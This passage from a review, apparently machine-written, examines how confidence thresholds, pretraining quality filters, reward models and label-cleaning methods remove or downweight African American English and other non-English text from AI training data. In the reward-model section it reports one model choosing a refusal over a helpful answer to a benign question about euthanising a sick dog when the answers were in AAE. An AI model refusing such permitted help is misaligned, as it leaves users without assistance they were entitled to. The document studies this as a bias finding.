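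### Ruling out the translations

Every MASSIVE request was first written in English, so clumsy translation might have lowered confidence in the other languages. To check this, Yao and colleagues used 622 requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written and people had then translated into English. Among requests that the model got right in both versions, the English translation still passed the threshold more often, by 28.5 percentage points on gpt-6-luna, 33.4 on Microsoft's service and 25.0 on Perplexity's.

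These gaps are larger than the MASSIVE averages, but those averages include German and Japanese, where the gap is small. Swahili's 25-point gap is a fairer comparison. With only 31 to 40 requests per language, the native set shows the direction of the effect but is too small to rank the languages. A larger set, with 640 native requests in each of five languages and machine translations into English, gave average gaps of 13.3 to 32.1 points.

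The English instructions were another possible cause of the gap, because Swahili requests came with the question and option descriptions in English. In a smaller run of 150 requests per language, machine-translating the question and descriptions did not eliminate the gap on any of the three services, and on gpt-6-luna it widened the gap from 8.3 to 18.1 points. A stricter cut-off also increased English's average lead in coverage on gpt-6-luna, from 6 points at 0.7 to 15 points at 0.95.

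The gap depends on more than the language. At a threshold of 0.9, it almost closed when Yao and colleagues translated the requests into English before scoring them. A small classifier trained on MASSIVE requests in every language had a paired gap of only 1.8 points. However, that classifier passed 96% of its correct English answers, which leaves little room for a gap. In its worst language, 13.9% of the answers it passed were wrong, compared with at most 8.2% for the commercial services.

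These results compare languages rather than dialects, and the confidence threshold was applied to working services rather than to training data. Swahili shares far less with English than AAE shares with SAE, so the 72% and 51% figures can't be used to estimate the size of a dialect gap. The services also chose from a list, whereas developers who filter training data often score whole solutions.

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* has the nearest dialect figures, though they come from older models. Seven models answered 100 multiple-choice questions ten times each, in Standard American English (SAE) and in a machine-converted African American English (AAE) version. All seven gave more varied answers in AAE. For GPT-4, the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree, was 0.54 in SAE and 0.90 in AAE. Across the models, the increase in entropy ranged from 0.27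 to 0.47.

A filter that requires agreement would probably reject more of the AAE questions. But accuracy was also 9 to 14 points lower in AAE, and the entropy figures combine right and wrong answers. The extra rejections would include both correct answers and errors in unknown proportions, so we can't use the figures to calculate $a$ and $b$ in the share formula.

### When the model really is less accurate

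A developer might reply that the filter is working as intended when it removes more Swahili answers, because the model makes more mistakes in Swahili and its uncertainty there is real.

Yao and colleagues tested part of this by recalculating coverage as if the model were right 75% of the time in every language. They kept each language's own pass rates for right and wrong answers and changed only the mix:

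$$\text{coverage at 75\%} = 0.75 \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{correct}) + 0.25 \times P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})$$

English still led the average language by 6.9 to 9.0 points. For gpt-6-luna, the published figures imply that English's lead over Swahili shrinks from 23 points to roughly 18. About five points of the original gap therefore come from Swahili having fewer correct answers to pass, and the rest comes from its lower pass rate.

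The developer could still be right, because the lower pass rates might also be justified. In the earlier example, a perfectly calibrated model scores every SAE answer 0.9 and every AAE answer 0.7. Resetting both groups to 75% correct leaves coverage at a cut-off of 0.8 unchanged, at 100% for SAE and 0% for AAE. The full gap therefore remains even though the model's lower confidence in the AAE answers is justified.

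A test in Grimbly shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within the weaker group, in this case exam questions in African languages. Each model answered the questions from most to least confident, stopping before its error rate rose above its English error rate. On average, the seven models could answer 7.6% of the questions. They could have answered 50.8% if confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The English figure is 100% by definition, so lower accuracy accounts for 49 points of the shortfall and poor sorting for 43.

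Lower accuracy may explain the poor sorting, but the evidence depends on how the groups are matched. When Grimbly discarded correct English answers at random until English accuracy was equally low, confidence still sorted answers much better in English. When Grimbly instead kept only the hardest English questions, this advantage almost vanished, though most of it remained when comparing questions of equal difficulty in English. Grimbly concludes that the data can't distinguish a weaker confidence signal from questions that are harder for the model in the other languages.

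The objection is a good defence of the score but a much weaker defence of the resulting training set. If a filter drops a correct Swahili answer, the next model trains without it, however reasonable the low score was. The objection matters more for the choice of remedy, because lowering the cut-off for Swahili brings back wrong answers along with the right ones. When Yao and colleagues fitted each language's threshold to the same 5% error rate, English still had higher coverage.

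### How the spread of scores decides the outcome

The theory behind these results dates from 2020, when Jones, Sagawa and colleagues studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*). They define an answer's margin as the model's confidence if the answer is right and the negative of that confidence if it is wrong. For a question with two options, the confidence is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the chosen option. An answer with $p = 0.5$ has a confidence of 0, and an answer with $p = 0.9$ has a confidence of about 1.1.

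A threshold $\tau$ rejects every answer with a margin between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. If $F(m)$ is the share of a group's answers with a margin of at most $m$, the accuracy of the answers that pass is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Raising the threshold discards right answers on one side of zero and wrong answers on the other. Accuracy improves if it discards a larger fraction of the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of symmetric distributions, the direction of the change depends only on the group's accuracy before filtering. Raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if the model starts out right at least half the time, and never improves it otherwise. The class is called left-log-concave because the logarithm of $F$ is concave up to the mean, and it includes the normal distribution.

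The table applies this to three invented groups whose margins follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold is $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.88.

| Average margin | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy of answers that pass | Correct answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 82% | 45% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 22% |

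In the group that starts at 31% accuracy, the model is most confident when it is wrong, so the filter makes that group's data worse. The group that starts at 69% is closer to the usual situation with dialects. Filtering raises its accuracy by 13 points, so a developer who checked only the quality of the remaining data would approve of the filter. But the filter keeps only 45% of that group's correct answers, compared with 59% of the stronger group's. If the weaker group supplied 10% of the correct answers before filtering, it supplies 7.7% afterward.

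Average accuracy in the tests by Lin and colleagues was above one half in both dialects, but only slightly in AAE. On a harder set of problems, AAE could fall below one half while SAE stayed above it. If the margins were roughly symmetric, the same filter would then raise the share of correct answers in the SAE data and lower it in the AAE data.

Jones and colleagues also compared real classifiers with an imaginary filter that passes the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them at random, regardless of group. Every group then keeps the same fraction of its correct answers, so $a = b$ in the share formula. They prove that if two groups' margins follow the same log-concave distribution (such as the normal) except for a shift, the weaker group never does better under the real filter than under the imaginary one.

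Suppose the pool consists of the two invented groups, one 84% accurate and the other 69% accurate, with the weaker group supplying a tenth of all answers. The real filter would raise the weaker group's accuracy to only 82%, compared with 89% under the imaginary one. A weaker group keeps up only if enough of its answers are near zero margin, where a rising threshold removes them first. Here its error rate is about 1.9 times the stronger group's, but its share of answers at zero margin is only about 1.5 times as large.

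The experiments used five image and text datasets in which a shortcut usually gives the right answer. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, so a model that predicts hair colour can rely on gender and do badly on blond men. Its accuracy on the worst group started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. With bird photographs, chest X-rays and online comments, accuracy on the worst group improved in some cases but not others.

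On MultiNLI, a set of English sentence pairs, every group improved but the gap widened. When the classifier answered only half the examples, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Across the five datasets, the worst groups did substantially worse than they would have under the imaginary filter.

None of these groups was a dialect. Models that rely on shortcuts tend to make confident errors. Such errors may be rarer when a model merely finds a text unfamiliar, so CelebA is probably a poor guide to what happens to AAE. The result for shifted distributions applies more widely, because it requires only that one group's margins be lower. Jones and colleagues also trained models to do well on their worst group, which requires group labels. This training made the groups' margins much more alike, and raising the threshold then generally helped all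 of them.

### Fewer cases and more errors

When a model is less confident about a group's answers, the filter rejects more of them. A model can also be too confident where it is weak, and then the threshold lets errors through. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) set thresholds on English data so that about 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong, then applied them unchanged in eleven other languages, on two tasks.

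On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near the target and fewer answers passed, much as Yao and colleagues had found. For Jev, the commercial model that did well at labelling features of Indian English, 46.8% of English answers passed, compared with 10.8% of Swahili answers.

The other task was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Here the thresholds failed even in German and French. For the six models that Šuppa and Kopčan could assess, 7.8% to 12.4% of the accepted answers in those two languages were wrong, compared with 2.3% to 5.1% in English. They repeated the test on new items and got 8.4% to 13.2%. The error rate was higher still in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, where it averaged 22.4% for Kev-4B, a small model.

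On XNLI, Jev accepted 63% of its English answers and an average of 37% in those four languages, yet its error rate rose from 3.5% to 9.9%, so the extra errors didn't come from accepting more answers. The two tasks differ in both their translations and their questions, so the study can't show why the thresholds behaved differently on each.

Yao and colleagues also tested gpt-6-luna on XNLI with a cut-off of 0.9, and published enough detail to calculate what a training filter would keep. In English, 205 of 300 answers passed, 23 of them wrong. In Urdu, 140 passed, 40 of them wrong. The model's accuracy was 82% in English and 64% in Urdu, so the filter keeps about 74% of the correct English answers and 52% of the correct Urdu ones, nearly the same rates as for English and Swahili on MASSIVE. But 29% of the Urdu examples that pass have the wrong label, compared with 11% of the English ones. The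 share formula leaves out these errors because it counts only correct answers. Calibration error did reflect them this time, and it differed detectably from the English figure in 10 of the 14 other languages.

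## Quality filters and reward models that screen text by dialect

A language model learns most of its English from web pages, few of which contain an answer that can be marked right or wrong. Developers still have to filter these pages, because Common Crawl, the public archive that supplies much of this text, is full of spam, computer code and repeated legal notices. Before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers use a program to score every page and drop those with low scores. If pages in African American English (AAE) tend to score low, the model is trained on less AAE from the start.

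### How a program scores a page

A language identifier is a small classifier that estimates the probability that a page is in English. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the cut-offs that large projects have used: 0.5 for Meta's first LLaMA models, 0.65 for the RefinedWeb dataset and 0.99 for C4, which Google built from Common Crawl. The projects didn't all use the same identifier, so the 0.99 cut-off isn't necessarily the strictest.

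A quality classifier estimates how much a page resembles writing that the developer admires. To build one, a developer collects good examples, such as Wikipedia articles and books, and a random sample of web pages, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. The filter for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI released in 2020, was of this kind. It gives every word or short phrase $k$ a weight $w_k$, multiplies the weight by a measure $f_k(x)$ of how often the phrase occurs in page $x$, and turns the sum into a probability:

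$$P(\text{good source} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c + \sum_k w_k f_k(x))}}$$

The filter gives a negative weight to any phrase that is more common on random web pages than in the sources chosen as high quality. Wikipedia articles rarely use "finna", an AAE word for "about to", so it would probably lower a page's score whatever the page was about.

To build a perplexity filter, developers train a small language model only on text they consider good, with no examples of bad text, and keep the pages that the model predicts best. CCNet, a widely used set of tools for cleaning Common Crawl, does this with a model of Wikipedia that predicts each word from the four before it. Since language models generally give AAE text a lower probability than matching SAE text, such a filter would probably put AAE at a disadvantage.

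More recently, developers have used large language models to rate pages. For FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, Llama 3 70B scored a sample of pages for educational value. The developers then trained a small classifier to predict those scores, because running the large model on billions of pages would cost too much. QuRating also uses a language model to rate text, but on four criteria.

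Only some of these are confidence filters in the strict sense, which keep an example only if a model's certainty reaches a threshold. A perplexity cut-off qualifies because perplexity is calculated from token probabilities. A cut-off on a classifier's probability also qualifies, but that probability measures certainty about a label, such as "English", and not about whether the text is true. A rating doesn't qualify, since a language model can give a page the lowest rating with high confidence.

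| Screen | What it computes | A rule in use | Confidence filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language identifier | Probability that the page is in English | Keep at 0.5 or more (LLaMA) | Yes, for the label "English" |
| Quality classifier | Probability that the page comes from an admired source | Keep at 0.25 or more (RedPajama) | Yes, for the label "good source" |
| Quality classifier with sampling | The same probability | Keep high scorers more often (GPT-3) | No, a form of reweighting |
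| Perplexity filter | How predictable the page is to a model of Wikipedia | Cut at the 33rd or 67th percentile (CCNet) | Yes |
| Rating by a language model | A mark for quality or educational value | Keep pages with high marks (FineWeb-Edu) | No, unless the mark is the probability of a "yes" |
| Word lists and rules | Banned words, length, repetition | Drop any page with a listed word (C4) | No |

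### Thirteen filters out of sixteen

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, looked for AAE in 12 open collections of pretraining text, using a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built from tweets. Among the general-purpose collections, the classifier labelled the smallest share of documents as AAE in RedPajama (0.007%) and the largest in RedPajama-v2 (0.18%). The share in C4 was 0.07%. FineWeb-Edu had only 0.0009%, but its developers set out to collect educational pages, not everyday language.

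Filters can't be the only reason for such low figures. RedPajama-v2's developers filtered it very lightly so that others could try their own filters, and AAE still made up less than 0.2% of it. Deas and colleagues point out that transcripts of natural AAE speech are rare online. They suggest that the choice of sources may affect the amount of AAE in a collection more than the choice of filter does.

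To find out how filters score the AAE that is online, they took equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the tweet classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE or at least 80% likely to be white-aligned English. They ran 16 filters on both sets: a language identifier, a toxicity classifier, a perplexity filter, several quality classifiers and several raters based on language models. Because the filters use different scales, they converted each filter's scores to standard deviations from its mean, with higher scores meaning that a document is more likely to be kept. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents a lower average score than the white-aligned ones.

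The 16 filters are not all independent, because QuRating's four criteria appear to count as four of them and several of the quality classifiers share training data. Still, the same pattern appears across very different methods, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, so a developer who switched from one type of filter to another could easily end up with the same bias.

Two of the three exceptions were filters built on Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia's style is formal and contains little AAE. Wikipedia alone can't explain the exceptions, since five of the filters drew on it and at most three went against the trend. Topic may explain part of it. In a test by Lucy and colleagues, a classifier trained to score Wikipedia text highly put 21% of pages from music and band sites in its top tenth, and 25% of pages from film sites. Pages that the tweet classifier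 labels AAE often contain song lyrics or the names of rappers, so a Wikipedia filter might score them highly for their subject despite their grammar, though nobody has tested this.

The comparison has two weaknesses that probably make the dialect gap look larger than it is. The AAE documents were shorter, with an average length of 510 against 785 for the others, and quality filters tend to favour long documents. The AAE set may also have contained a lot of text that wasn't AAE. When three AAE speakers checked a sample from C4, they found AAE features in only 31% of the documents that the classifier rated 80% to 90% likely to be AAE, and in 23% of those it rated higher. Many of the documents without AAE features were lists of search terms and artists' names. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, some of the 13 filters may have been giving low scores to spam.

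Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on AAE from tweets, hip hop lyrics and transcripts of conversations. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts highest, which are the closest of the three to ordinary speech, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. But the test had no matching SAE conversations, so it can't show whether the filters would score the same conversation equally in both dialects.

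### From average scores to missing pages

As with confidence scores, the loss depends on the cut-off as well as the gap in averages. Suppose that AAE pages score 0.3 standard deviations lower than other pages on average, and that both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread. A filter that keeps 90% of the other pages would keep 84% of the AAE pages, while one that keeps 10% would keep only 5.7%. Deas and colleagues did not apply the filters at their working thresholds, so their 13-out-of-16 result shows the direction of the effect but not the size of the loss.

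C4's makers dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist, mostly of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this disproportionately removed text in AAE and pages that mention gay, lesbian and other minority identities. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 AAE-labelled documents in a version of C4 made without the blocklist and 280,604 in the standard version. The blocklist removed 37% of the AAE-labelled documents, compared with about 8% of all documents, which multiplied the odds that a document is in AAE by about 0.68.

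The blocklist also changed what kind of AAE was left. Before filtering, the most frequent AAE feature was the missing "is" or "are", as in "he running". After filtering, it was far less common, and the order of the most frequent features was different. The filter only looks for words, so the change may have happened because writers who leave out "is" are more likely to use a listed word on the same page.

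The share of AAE-labelled documents fell much more between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that the educational classifier rated highly. It went from about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample to 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtieth as much. Most of that drop could be due to topic, since song lyrics and social media posts have little educational value in any dialect, but either way FineWeb-Edu gives a model proportionally less AAE text to learn from. Separating the effect of topic from that of dialect would require running the classifier on school lessons in both AAE and SAE.

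The newest collections in the study came out around the end of 2024, so the counts don't cover filters that developers adopted in 2025 or 2026. These collections include the two used to train the open model OLMo 2, in which AAE made up 0.02% and 0.03% of documents. Deas and colleagues also had no access to the training data of closed models such as GPT-4o. A developer who uses a classifier for educational value today has good reason to check for a drop like FineWeb-Edu's, but it may not be the same size.

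*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) shows that filtering image data can widen one gap while favouring a different minority. The study examined DataComp, a collection of captioned images from the web. DataComp's filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and its caption into two lists of numbers. The more closely the lists match, the higher the score, and DataComp's developers kept the top 30% of pairs. The score measures how well the caption fits the picture, so it isn't strictly a confidence score, but the threshold works the same way.

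Hong and colleagues used commercial software to guess the gender of people in about 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The pass rate for images labelled male was only 3.8 percentage points higher, but because less than a third of images passed overall, they were about 1.15 times as likely to pass. This raised the ratio of male to female images from 1.42 to 1.64.

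The pattern differed for race. When the researchers grouped the faces using a different method, images labelled Black passed most often and those labelled Asian least often, with white and Latino in between. Software that classifies faces by race or gender makes many mistakes, so the exact rates are doubtful. The results suggest that a group's size alone is not enough to predict the direction of a filter's bias.

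### What "quality" measures besides dialect

Older research on quality filters shows what else affects their scores, though it didn't measure dialect. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description. They trained it to separate Wikipedia, books and popular online articles from random web pages, which it did with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 student newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools, because they could match each school to census data on its neighbourhood.

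Articles from richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

Topic mattered far more. Among 10,000 opinion articles, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. If the length effect carried over to the documents that Deas and colleagues compared, the AAE set would score five or six points lower on this filter because its documents are shorter. AAE also appears mostly in conversation, where "I" and "you" are common. A filter could therefore remove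 AAE at a higher rate even if the dialect's grammar had no effect on the scores, and adding formal AAE essays to the sources treated as high quality wouldn't fix that.

The rebuilt filter's scores were a poor measure of both the truth of a text and the skill of its writer. Developers might accept these preferences if the scores tracked either more closely. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference between the two groups. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question predicted the scores much better than the grades did. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored far above the rest, perhaps because so many of the admired articles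 deal with similar subjects.

Lucy and colleagues extended this work to adult writers in 2024. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to identify the owner's occupation and location, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. When they removed the tenth of pages that each filter scored lowest, their version of the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages. News correspondents had 38% of their pages in the top tenth. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the model-based quality filters.

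The language identifiers had a regional bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. The identifier sometimes mistook foreign names for another language, and some pages did contain two languages. Neither problem is specific to dialects, but both could affect a speaker of Singaporean English who writes a few words of Malay or Chinese.

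Lucy and colleagues found that nearly every filter favoured individuals' websites over organisations', even when the topic was the same. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. A set of hand-written rules for length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Company pages were often short and repetitive. Informal writing therefore does not always score low, and a blog in AAE might score higher than a product page in SAE.

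### The case for filtering

Developers who defend quality filters can point out that the web is a poor source of AAE. The three AAE speakers who checked C4 for Deas and colleagues judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features probably didn't come from a native speaker. They thought a machine had written most of those. Others were advertisements by companies imitating AAE, or forum posts that exaggerated it. A model trained on such text would learn a caricature of AAE. Song lyrics are also a problem, because people rarely talk to a chatbot in the style of rap lyrics, and 12% of the AAE-labelled documents shared a run of at least eight tokens with a hip hop song.

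The speakers also rated 28.9% of the AAE texts as inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. Their judgements varied a lot, and on stereotypes the three agreed no more often than expected by chance, so the 24.5% is a rough estimate at best.

These percentages all describe text that the C4 blocklist kept, but a defence of filtering depends on what it removed, and the evidence on that is mixed. Both problems were more common before the blocklist was applied, so it did remove some of the worst text. The lyrics figure was also higher without the blocklist, at nearly 15%, which implies that up to a fifth of the removed documents contained lyrics. But the speakers also found AAE more often in the documents the blocklist removed than in those it kept. It therefore removed real dialect at a higher rate along with the offensive text, and it kept a good deal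 of advertising and imitation.

Switching off the filter to recover AAE would therefore be a bad alternative, because much of the recovered text would be lyrics, slurs and lists of search terms. Deas and colleagues also warn that collecting more AAE without the speakers' consent could put their privacy at risk. These are good reasons to filter, but they don't justify scoring a page partly by its dialect, which is a poor indicator of whether the page is spam.

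### Choosing the best of several answers

After pretraining, developers often use a reward model to select text that a language model has written itself. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model gives each one a score $r(x, y_i)$, and the developer keeps the highest scorer:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i}\; r(x, y_i)$$

The winning answer can go to a user or into the training set for the next model. This method has no fixed threshold and rejects an answer only when another answer to the same prompt scores higher, so a small preference for one dialect can decide between two equally good answers.

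Generating more candidates can increase the effect of this preference. Suppose that half the answers are in AAE and half in SAE, all equally good, and that the reward model scores SAE half a standard deviation higher on average (again an invented figure). If the scores are normally distributed, the top-scoring answer is in AAE 36% of the time with two candidates but only 28% of the time with 16. With many candidates, the top score comes from the far upper end of the distribution, where a shift in the average makes the biggest difference. In practice, a model may never write an AAE answer unless asked to, which leaves the reward model no AAE answers to select.

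Mire and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such a preference. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and used translation rules to make AAE versions of the prompts and answers. The 17 reward models picked the better answer about 78% of the time in SAE and 74% in AAE. All 17 did worse in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. Best-of-n selection would therefore pick somewhat worse answers when both the prompt and the answers are in AAE, even with no SAE answers among the candidates.

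Some of the errors came from the wording of the answers alone. For example, the prompt "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?" was identical in both versions. One reward model chose a sympathetic reply that recommended a vet when the answers were in SAE, but chose a refusal to help when the same answers were in AAE. A model trained on that second choice would have learned to turn the user away.

When Mire and colleagues compared each SAE answer with its AAE translation, all 17 reward models scored SAE higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They also scored SAE answers higher when the prompt was in AAE. Some users may want SAE answers, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used SAE. But a developer who relies on the reward model never finds out what a particular user would prefer, and the next model gets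 less training in writing AAE for those who want it.

The preference largely disappeared on text written by people. In 2,365 pairs of tweets and other AAE texts with human-written SAE versions, six reward models significantly preferred SAE, nine preferred AAE and two had no clear preference. Mire and colleagues think this is partly because tweets are unlike the text that reward models usually score, and partly because these pairs had no prompt. The translation rules are another likely cause. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the output of one set of rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model that penalizes awkward writing would give these translations lower scores even if it did not penalize AAE itself.

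Yang tested ten newer reward models in August 2026 and found a weaker and less consistent bias. Each model scored the correct answer to a reasoning problem twice, once after the SAE version of the problem and once after the human-written AAE version. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher after the SAE version for programming problems and after the AAE version for logic and planning problems, with no significant difference for maths.

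The direction also depended on how the developers built the reward model. Two reward models from the research institute Ai2 started from versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but favoured different dialects, so a developer can't infer a reward model's dialect preference from its maker or size. The one built from the base version favoured SAE by 0.41 points, and the one built from the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE by 0.19.

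Yang also scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens found only in dialect text, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on average than tokens found only in SAE text, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Reward models therefore probably do not simply penalise dialect words wherever they occur. The result is weak evidence that they score words higher for being AAE, though, because the words also differ in meaning, and some, such as "Calculate", would be odd answers to the question in any variety of English.

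Yang's results are compatible with those of Mire and colleagues because the two tests apply to different ways of selecting data. Yang changed the dialect of the problem and kept the answer the same. In best-of-n selection, every candidate answers the same prompt, so if the reward model takes 0.4 points off for an AAE prompt, all the candidates lose 0.4 points and the same one is selected. Best-of-n is affected by how the reward model scores SAE answers against AAE answers. The evidence there shows a strong preference for SAE over machine-translated AAE and no consistent preference on human writing.

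A bias against AAE prompts matters when a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only examples with a reward above a fixed level. With reward models like the ones Yang tested, that rule would tend to remove more of the AAE versions of programming problems and fewer of the AAE versions of planning problems. Pooling the tasks could hide both effects, because they would partly cancel out.

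## Label cleaning when annotators disagree

Developers also use confidence to look for mistakes in human-written labels. Suppose ten people rate the message "you a fool" for a dataset of offensive language. Eight call it offensive. The other two speak AAE, the dialect of the message, and say it isn't. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that white audiences may read "you're a fool" as an insult, while in African American communities it is often banter. The two AAE speakers may well have understood the message better than the other eight raters.

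When two of ten annotators disagree with the rest, many developers keep only the majority's label, so the two dissenting labels disappear before any cleaning starts. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that this silences minority raters on subjects such as toxicity, where no universal truth exists. Other developers keep all ten labels as separate training examples, and the cleaning method then determines what happens to the two dissenting ones.

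### Confident Learning, step by step

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method for finding wrong labels. It needs a probability for every label from a model that has not trained on that example. The developer splits the data into four parts, trains a model on three, scores the fourth, and repeats this until every part has scores. All ten copies of the message should go into the same part, because otherwise the model trains on some copies and learns how raters labelled them. Say the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.8 and "not offensive" 0.2. (All the scores for this message are invented.)

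Each class then gets its own threshold. For class $j$, it is the average probability that the model gives to $j$ over the set $X_j$ of examples that raters labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j}\hat{p}(j \mid x)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for "offensive" and 0.75 for "not offensive". The method treats a label as an error if the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, the most probable one counts. Here only "offensive" reaches its threshold, since 0.8 is above 0.7 and 0.2 is below 0.75. The method keeps the eight "offensive" labels and flags the two "not offensive" labels as errors.

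The developer deletes the flagged examples and trains a new model on the rest, giving more weight to classes that lost examples. The weights can correct the balance between offensive and inoffensive messages, but not the balance between dialects within a class. All eight remaining labels for the message are "offensive", so the new model's training data contains no record of the disagreement.

The filter doesn't always remove dissenting labels. If most offensive messages in the dataset are blatant, the threshold for "offensive" might be 0.9. The message would then reach neither threshold, and the filter would keep all ten labels.

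Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method identifies exactly the mislabeled examples. Two of their assumptions are doubtful for offensive language. The first is that every example has a single true label. The second is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for photographs, where people confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs. For messages, it would mean that raters wrongly call harmless AAE offensive no more often than harmless SAE.

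There is good evidence that raters wrongly call tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive more often than other tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues in which telling raters a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. If most raters make this mistake, the model learns it from their labels. Confident Learning can then keep the majority's wrong labels and delete the correct ones.

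### Two other ways to find suspect labels

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, score labels while the model is training on them. Training passes over the data several times, and each pass is an epoch. An example's confidence is the average probability of its given label $y$ over $E$ epochs:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y \mid x)$$

A label's confidence is the mean probability the model gives it across training epochs, and its variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities. Suppose eight annotators label a message "offensive" and two label it "not offensive", and the model's probability of "offensive" is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 over five epochs. The eight majority labels have a confidence of 0.74 and the two dissenting labels have 0.26. Variability is 0.08 for both. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples with low confidence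 and low variability "hard to learn", and suspect that many of them have wrong labels.

To check this, they reread samples from two datasets without seeing the original labels. Of the examples that a confidence-based detector had flagged, 67% in one dataset and 76% in the other were "mislabeled or ambiguous", compared with 13% and 4% of the unflagged ones. This is good evidence that the detector finds examples worth rereading, but weaker evidence for deleting them, because an ambiguous example may have nothing wrong with its label. They also found that low confidence often went with disagreement between human raters.

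Dataset Cartography's experiments give a reason to keep hard examples, and its method doesn't require deleting them. On WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about who or what a sentence refers to, a model trained on the highest-confidence third of the data scored 69.4%. Training on a random third gave 73.3%, and training on the hard-to-learn third gave 77.9%, close to the 79.7% from all the data.

Small-loss selection treats labels with high loss as suspect and drops them during training. The loss is higher for a less probable label. If a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22 for that label and 1.61 for "not offensive". In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) train two networks at once. From each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss, and the other network trains on them. The share they discard rises over the first ten epochs to the assumed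 rate of wrong labels. If a batch held only the ten copies of the message and the assumed rate were 20%, both networks would drop exactly the two dissenting labels.

The exchange keeps one network's errors from feeding directly back into it. It probably does little for the AAE speakers, because both networks learn from the same majority. Han and colleagues tested the method on images whose labels they had changed at random. On a set of handwritten digits with 45% of the labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 87.6%. Each handwritten digit has one right label, so this gain doesn't show how well the method works when raters disagree for a reason.

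### Keeping the easy third of a toxicity dataset

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how this kind of selection affects text in African American English (AAE). They used a dataset of 86,000 tweets, 32,000 of them labelled toxic, and estimated each tweet's dialect with the classifier by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. They then used Dataset Cartography to select the easiest third of the training tweets, where the model's confidence in the given label is high and steady, and the hardest third. Both selections kept the original proportions of toxic and non-toxic tweets.

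The table compares models trained on each selection. The last two columns come from a separate set of tweets by users who had reported their race.

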